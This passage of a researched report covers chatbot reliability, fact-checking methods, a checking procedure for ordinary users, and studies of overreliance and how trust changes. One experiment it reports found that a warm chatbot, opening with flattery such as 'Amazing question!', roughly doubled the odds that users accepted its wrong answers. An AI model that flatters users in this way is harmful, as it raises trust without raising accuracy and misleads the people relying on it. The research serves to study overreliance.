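| Vote by nine models (Kohli) | The best single model | +0.2, −6.5 and −2.5 points on three sets of questions |
| Debate among copies of one model (Ferreira and colleagues) | One answer from that model | +3.3 to +6.6 points on three tasks, about 0 on arithmetic |
| Debate among copies of one model (Ferreira and colleagues) | Vote over nine answers from that model | About 0 on three tasks, −2.3 points on the fourth |
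| Debate among three different models (Ferreira and colleagues) | Vote over nine answers from the same three models | −1.0 point |
| Choice by several models (*LLMs as a Jury*) | The commonest of 12 answers from one model | +0.5 to +20 points |

The results are consistent if a panel helps mainly when its members fail on different questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that if all the models get the same share β of the questions wrong, and these are the same questions for every model, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one unless something in the question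 indicates which model to trust.

Disagreement between chatbots is often more useful than agreement, and it is fairly common. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in one large test.

Taking the majority view is a poor way to settle a disagreement between chatbots. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes 1,754 debates among three models, in which the majority was right in 74.3% of debates and the outvoted model was right in another 10%. Users should look up the point on which the chatbots differ.

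### When an error comes back as a source

A chatbot's mistake can lead to a source that seems to confirm it. A chatbot invents a fact, someone publishes the answer without checking it, and a search engine indexes the page. When another user asks about the subject, a chatbot with web search finds the page and cites it. The page looks like a second source, but it adds no evidence for the claim, because it would contain the claim whether or not the claim was true.

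Fabricated material has reached publications that look respectable. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reports that a publication by the accounting firm contained many AI hallucinations. In June 2026, Techdirt's *hallucinations* page carried an article about News-USA Today, a site that in two months had quoted five invented experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

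As an experiment, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the information as fact, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). *Bixonimania*, an article about the case, reports that a peer-reviewed medical journal also cited the fake research. Someone who checked the chatbots' answers against the journal would have found that they agreed, although both were repeating the same invention.

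The papers named a fake scientist at a university that doesn't exist. Anyone who looked up the university could have discovered the problem without knowing any medicine.

### How professional fact-checkers work

Fact-checkers try to trace a claim to its origin. After an Air India flight crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, people shared a clip that supposedly showed it. Full Fact found that the footage dated from January 2023, so it could not show the crash, however many people had shared it.

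They also look for the primary document, such as the law, court ruling or dataset that a claim relies on. Someone still has to read the document to check that it supports the claim. Grok, for example, treated a lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence of when preparations for a project called Number 10 North had begun, but the notice concerned something else.

Another step is to ask the people concerned. Lego confirmed to Full Fact that special offers circulating on Facebook were not genuine. Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* examined an image that appeared to show the men at a Birmingham hospital. It found that the image came from Google's AI tools, and the police said there had been no disorder at the city's hospitals. The police statement added weight to the technical evidence because the police could have contradicted it.

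Fact-checkers also publish corrections to their own work, so people who relied on the first version can find out what changed. A chatbot may give a better answer the next day, but nobody tells the person who received the earlier one.

Fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site by leaving it to see what others say about whoever runs it, a practice called lateral reading. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people think aloud while evaluating live websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The historians and students often trusted features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to investigate the organisation behind the site, and they reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

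Some historians and students left the site but searched badly. They clicked on whatever ranked near the top or searched for an exact phrase without quotation marks (Stanford University, 2017). Fact-checkers looked over the results before choosing one.

The study compared people from different professions, so some of the fact-checkers' advantage may have come from knowing more about the web. But other people can learn the habit. Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in an article also titled *Lateral reading*, taught it in an online college course, and students used it more often afterwards. Neither study involved chatbots. The only publisher to investigate behind a chatbot's answer is the company that runs the chatbot, so a user has to look into the sources the answer cites.

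### Chatbots as fact-checkers

People now ask chatbots to check claims for them. Renault and colleagues (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million requests for Grok or Perplexity to check posts on X over about eight months in 2025.

For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Professional fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods, so chatbots may be useful for confirming true claims that people doubt. However, the 51.4% is based on Grok's own verdicts. In a sample, Perplexity agreed with about four in five of Grok's verdicts when it could reach its own, though the two chatbots may share some errors.

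Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred to unnamed reports or searches, so a reader couldn't trace the evidence or tell whether it was independent of the post.

Wack and Warren also describe a comparison by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The professionals agreed so little that coming close to their rate is a low standard for Grok to meet.

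In August 2026, Full Fact published a trial of chatbots on new false claims. Reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question just before each fact check appeared, then asked again afterwards.

Of the 39 major errors on Full Fact's list, 33 came before publication and six after. In 12 of the 33 cases, chatbots from at least two companies made the same mistake. Grok and two Gemini models, for example, misidentified a video of a gas explosion in Russia as a fire in Belfast. Some agreement was inevitable, because many questions were only about whether an image was real. But in any of these 12 cases, a user who asked a second chatbot could have been falsely reassured.

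The fact checks often helped. Every chatbot that had accepted the fake picture of the aircraft window corrected itself after Full Fact published its article. But two Gemini models continued to accept an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. When a chatbot corrects itself by citing Full Fact, its answer and the article count as one source.

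OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. These are fair reasons not to treat the results as an error rate for the apps. Google also said its Gemini website consistently debunked the claims in a retest, but Full Fact had published its articles before the retest, so it can't show how Gemini would have answered without them.

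The chatbots did much better in NPR's test, perhaps because NewsGuard had already identified the false stories and some corrections were online. Chatbots seem most useful as fact-checkers after a person has checked the story, and least useful in the first hours of a news event.

### A checking procedure for ordinary users

Few people have time to check everything, so the effort should depend on what a mistake would cost.

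| If the answer is wrong | How far to go |
|---|---|
| Nothing much happens, as with trivia | Accept the answer, or do step 1 |
| You mislead other people or lose a little money | Do steps 1 to 3 |
| You risk your health, savings or legal position, or someone's reputation | Do all five steps |

1. Pick out the claim that your decision depends on. Ask the chatbot a neutral question about it and request the original source.
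2. Open the source and follow its links back to where the claim began. Make sure the original says what the chatbot says it does.
3. Leave the page and look up who published it and what they gain from it.
4. Find a second source with its own access to the facts, such as a witness, an official record or a reporter who was there. Make sure it didn't rely on the first source or on a chatbot.
5. Read the primary document or ask someone responsible, such as a pharmacist about a drug or the tax office about a deadline.

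If a step turns up nothing and a mistake would be costly, wait or ask an expert.

Suppose a friend sends you one of the videos from Full Fact's trial, which shows a large fire, and says it is an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. If the claim is false, sharing the video would mislead other people, so steps 1 to 3 are the minimum before deciding whether to share it.

In the trial, comparing answers from three chatbots did not settle where or when the clip was filmed, or what it showed. Grok called it a missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it matched footage of a fire in a residential building in Tel Aviv, which the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated it to October 2024. Two answers gave Tel Aviv and two gave October 2024, but Grok and ChatGPT described different events.

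ChatGPT's answer is the easiest to check because it names an outlet and a date. You can look for the N12 post and compare it with the clip. If you can't find a match, you can search the web for earlier copies using a still from the clip, then check who posted them. Suppose this leads to a post that places the fire in Glasgow, from an account you know nothing about.

You could stop there and not share the clip. If you want to know what it shows, step 4 is to look for a Glasgow news report with the reporter's own photographs and compare the buildings. A report with matching buildings might turn up 90% of the time if the clip came from Glasgow and 1% of the time if it didn't. If you still give Glasgow odds of only 1 to 10, finding one would multiply those odds by 90, raising them to 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. The fire was near Glasgow Central Station, so your friend and all three chatbots were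 wrong.

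## Whether people check, and how trust changes over time

Checking procedures help only the people who use them, and in experiments many people accept wrong answers even when they can open a search engine with one click. What makes them trust an answer often has little to do with whether it is right.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) treats trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects someone else to act well. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on a chatbot's answer. The two can differ, as when someone tells a pollster that they distrust chatbots but then relies on one to find out when the pharmacy closes. Trust is warranted if reliance rises and falls with the chatbot's reliability on the kind of question asked.

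Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time when Maria asks it to convert recipe measurements, but only 60% of the time when she asks about parking rules in her town. She can rely on the same chatbot too little for one purpose and too much for the other:

| Question | Maria accepts the answer | Maria looks it up first |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe measurements (98% right) | Warranted trust | Too little reliance |
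| Parking rules (60% right) | Too much reliance | Warranted caution |

### What people do with a wrong answer

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car or making a diagnosis. O'Laughlin's employer, the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), announced the review in October.

The review separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance. A person can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only two examined scepticism and six examined verification. So when a warning changes people's decisions, researchers usually can't tell whether it helped people find errors or only discouraged them from using the chatbot.

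In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) provide better evidence on checking because they recorded which web pages people opened. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 answered each question, and the researchers made three of its six answers wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a web search button or use any other site.

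Eighty-two people opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but whether the answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. Checking therefore looks more like a personal habit than a response to bad answers. People who trusted chatbots more were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these differences cancelled out overall. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected it.

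People were no more accurate when they opened more ordinary websites, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which search results are often misleading. They were more accurate when they consulted another AI tool, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was already right.

Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users for *Verification Without Distrust* and found no link between trust and checking. Of those users, 67% said they double-check information before acting on it. This is weaker evidence than the browser records because most of those surveyed were students and the survey measured trust and checking with one question each.

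People can also do badly when the chatbot has the right answer, like the physicians who left good AI advice out of their plans. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual resources.

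### How often people open the links

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a British survey in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. The AOP has an interest in drawing attention to low figures, because publishers lose readers when people don't click.

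The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, reports in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) that 4% of respondents in 27 countries said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, the share who said they click through always or often was 42%, according to Press Gazette, and it ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

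The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) includes an earlier survey about AI answers in search engines, which YouGov ran for the institute and the University of Copenhagen. Of people who had seen such answers, 33% said they always or often click the links and 28% said they rarely or never do.

All these figures are self-reported. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) instead recorded what people did. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website that added zero, one or five links to each answer. Participants used the mouse to check the links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the study, and three of its authors worked at the accounting firm Deloitte.

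The participants in that experiment had little to lose from a wrong answer, so people may check more often in daily life. But Yazan and colleagues' browser records also suggest that people rarely use chatbots' links. Links from the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited, so those who checked nearly always used other sources.

### Cues that raise trust without raising accuracy

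In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers more when they came with links, and one link raised trust as much as five. Even random links, taken from other people's questions, raised trust, although less than relevant ones. The website added the links after ChatGPT had written its answer, so they couldn't have made the answer more accurate. People who checked the links tended to trust the answers less.

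The name of a source can have a similar effect. In the AOP's survey, over 90% of people trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with about 10% if they completely distrusted it (Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*). This is reasonable if the answer reports the source correctly, but some answers don't. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story to *Le Point*.

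A friendly tone can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a warm chatbot, which used emojis and opened its answers with "Amazing question!" They estimated that the warm version roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was about as large, though less certain. Warmth therefore seems to make people agree more without helping them tell which answers are right.

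Blanchard and colleagues report that in an experiment with 308 people by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

### Cues that help people reject wrong answers

A useful cue reduces reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. Sources can do this if people read them. Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when its sources contained helpful information. People also took contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

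Search results can help people recognize both hallucinated and accurate text. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 560 people rated the accuracy of AI-written text. Those who saw search results gave hallucinated text lower ratings than those who didn't. People who ran their own searches also gave accurate text higher ratings.

The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 400-person test of three approaches: a disclaimer, highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in some settings, but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. Another set of experiments had better results by matching the confidence of the model's wording to its accuracy. Uncertain wording can help only if it appears mainly in answers likely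 to be wrong.

General warnings are the easiest measure for a company to adopt and seem to work least well. In a randomised trial with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Another experiment lowered people's general trust in AI, but specific false claims influenced them as much as before. Specific information looks more promising. In three kinds of task, people caught more of an AI system's errors when researchers told them where it tended to fail.

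Even a personal warning may not be enough to make someone check a chatbot's answers. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case. He promised not to do it again, but cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

### How trust changes with experience

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an adviser's record. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. On the fifth, it always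 disagreed with the student. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

These are the shares of students who came round to the adviser's answer when it had disagreed with them:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

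Most students followed the adviser before it had any record and grew more cautious only after seeing errors. Acceptance probably rose on the fifth question because it was one the student had been unsure about. Even so, 61% of students accepted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. When an adviser that had always been right argued for a false answer on the fifth question, it persuaded 96% of the students.

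People needed to find out the right answers to learn this. Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, people followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, they followed helpful advisers 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. The rates with feedback are lower than in the table, probably because later experiments ended with a question the person had felt sure about. The results without feedback are probably closer to ordinary use, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know and may never find out that an answer was wrong.

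Students could tell that the always-wrong adviser made many errors, but not why. It had been instructed to argue for an incorrect answer, but students rated that explanation about as likely as "made errors". Real chatbots are wrong only occasionally, so their errors would be harder to notice.

Much of the evidence on how trust falls and recovers comes from studies of robots, whose failures are usually easier to see than a chatbot's. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a successful delivery, then fell to 57.0 after it failed, a drop nearly twice as large as the earlier gain.

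Early errors may damage trust the most. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which trust in a robot fell more sharply after its first failure than after later ones. Yazan and colleagues found that a wrong first answer had no significant effect on how people used their chatbot. But nobody told the participants that the answer was wrong, and an error can hardly reduce trust if the user doesn't notice it.

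Trust can recover, too. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people who heard an explanation after a robot broke their trust ended with trust scores nearly as high as before. Their final average was 7.89, compared with 6.21 for those who heard no explanation. Each group had only 19 people. An explanation may restore trust without making the robot more reliable, so recovery isn't always a good thing.

Checking seems to decline with use. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos over three rounds. By the third round, 10% fewer people watched the relevant part of a short video before answering, and 15% more went straight to the AI. For long videos, the changes were 6% and 17%. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, 14 participants (21%) gradually left the checking to the chatbot. One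 wrote that the chatbot had checked the stories, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

It is less clear that correct answers cause the decline. People also get tired or bored, and neither study compared a long run of correct answers with a mixed one. Trust can even grow when performance doesn't improve. "Oops, I Did It Again" cites a study in which people came to trust a robot more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same.

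### Surveys repeated over the years

Repeated surveys show that use is rising. Across six countries, weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% of people in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute. In its larger news survey, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% between 2025 and 2026. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though the wording of the question changed (Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026)). NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use for health questions grew most among first-time users and people aged 45 and over.

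The surveys provide less evidence about changes in trust. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots. The share was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. Using chatbots may have increased people's trust in them, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to try them. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

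Many people use chatbots despite noticing errors. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a December Pew report, found that this share had risen since 2025. Of those who ever get news this way, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This figure measures the errors people notice, so it could rise because chatbots get worse or because readers get better at spotting mistakes.

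People can use chatbots without trusting the companies behind them. In a CNN poll in June 2026, 69% of Americans said they trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. Good Morning America, which covered the poll, also reported that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 54% in 2024.

### What could earn warranted trust

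Consistency is one possible basis for trust, and Full Fact's daily benchmark offers a way to measure it, but a chatbot can be consistently wrong. None of the studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues tested whether people rely on a chatbot more sensibly if they know how consistent it is.

One study in the review gives some direct support for having chatbots admit ignorance. It found that people's behaviour changed when an AI system said it had no data on a question. The reviewers doubt that a company's chatbot would often volunteer this. Such statements also help only if they are accurate, since a chatbot that says "I don't know" at random gives users no guidance.

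In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot made an error, and then the chatbot itself, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected it. All three corrections repaired the false belief, but the chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. This gives companies a reason to have chatbots admit mistakes, though people may be right to trust a chatbot less if it is often wrong. The experiment tested corrections within a conversation, so it doesn't show whether a public list of past errors would help.

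The case for publishing accuracy figures is stronger. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to detect lies in game show transcripts with advice from an AI system. When the system was poor and people didn't know its accuracy, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how accurate it was. A good system helped whether or not people knew its accuracy.

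Maria's chatbot is good at recipes and bad at parking rules, so a single accuracy figure would not help her much. She needs to see its record on each subject. The experiments in which people learned where an AI system tends to fail support this, although they tested descriptions of weaknesses, not published tables of results.

Independent testing should make such records more believable, because few Americans trust AI companies. But the accuracy figure in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment came from the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would respond differently to a company's figure than to an outside tester's.

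### Whether checking defeats the purpose

One objection to checking answers is that a chatbot saves no time if the user has to check everything. Yazan and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect people to verify every response, and they cite research in which 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations contained something worth checking.

The usual reply is that checking can follow the stakes, as in the procedure for ordinary users. A check is worth making if

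*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs Maria £1 of her time and catches nine errors in ten. If the chatbot gets parking rules wrong 40% of the time and a fine is £60, checking them saves her 0.4 × 0.9 × £60, or £21.60 on average. Even if the chatbot improved to 95% accuracy, a check would still save £2.70. If it gets recipe measurements wrong 2% of the time and a wrong one wastes £5 of ingredients, checking saves only 9p, which is less than the check costs.

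People say they already check some kinds of answers more carefully than others. Many respondents told the Reuters Institute that they verify AI answers about health and politics. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always checked facts, but only 37% said they always checked creative ideas. Experiments have not yet confirmed this pattern. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how carefully people check different subjects, and the questions in Yazan and colleagues' experiment all had equally low stakes.

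Estimating *q* is the hard part, because people often misjudge which answers are likely to be wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. Feeling familiar with a topic is therefore a poor reason to skip the check when a mistake would have serious consequences.
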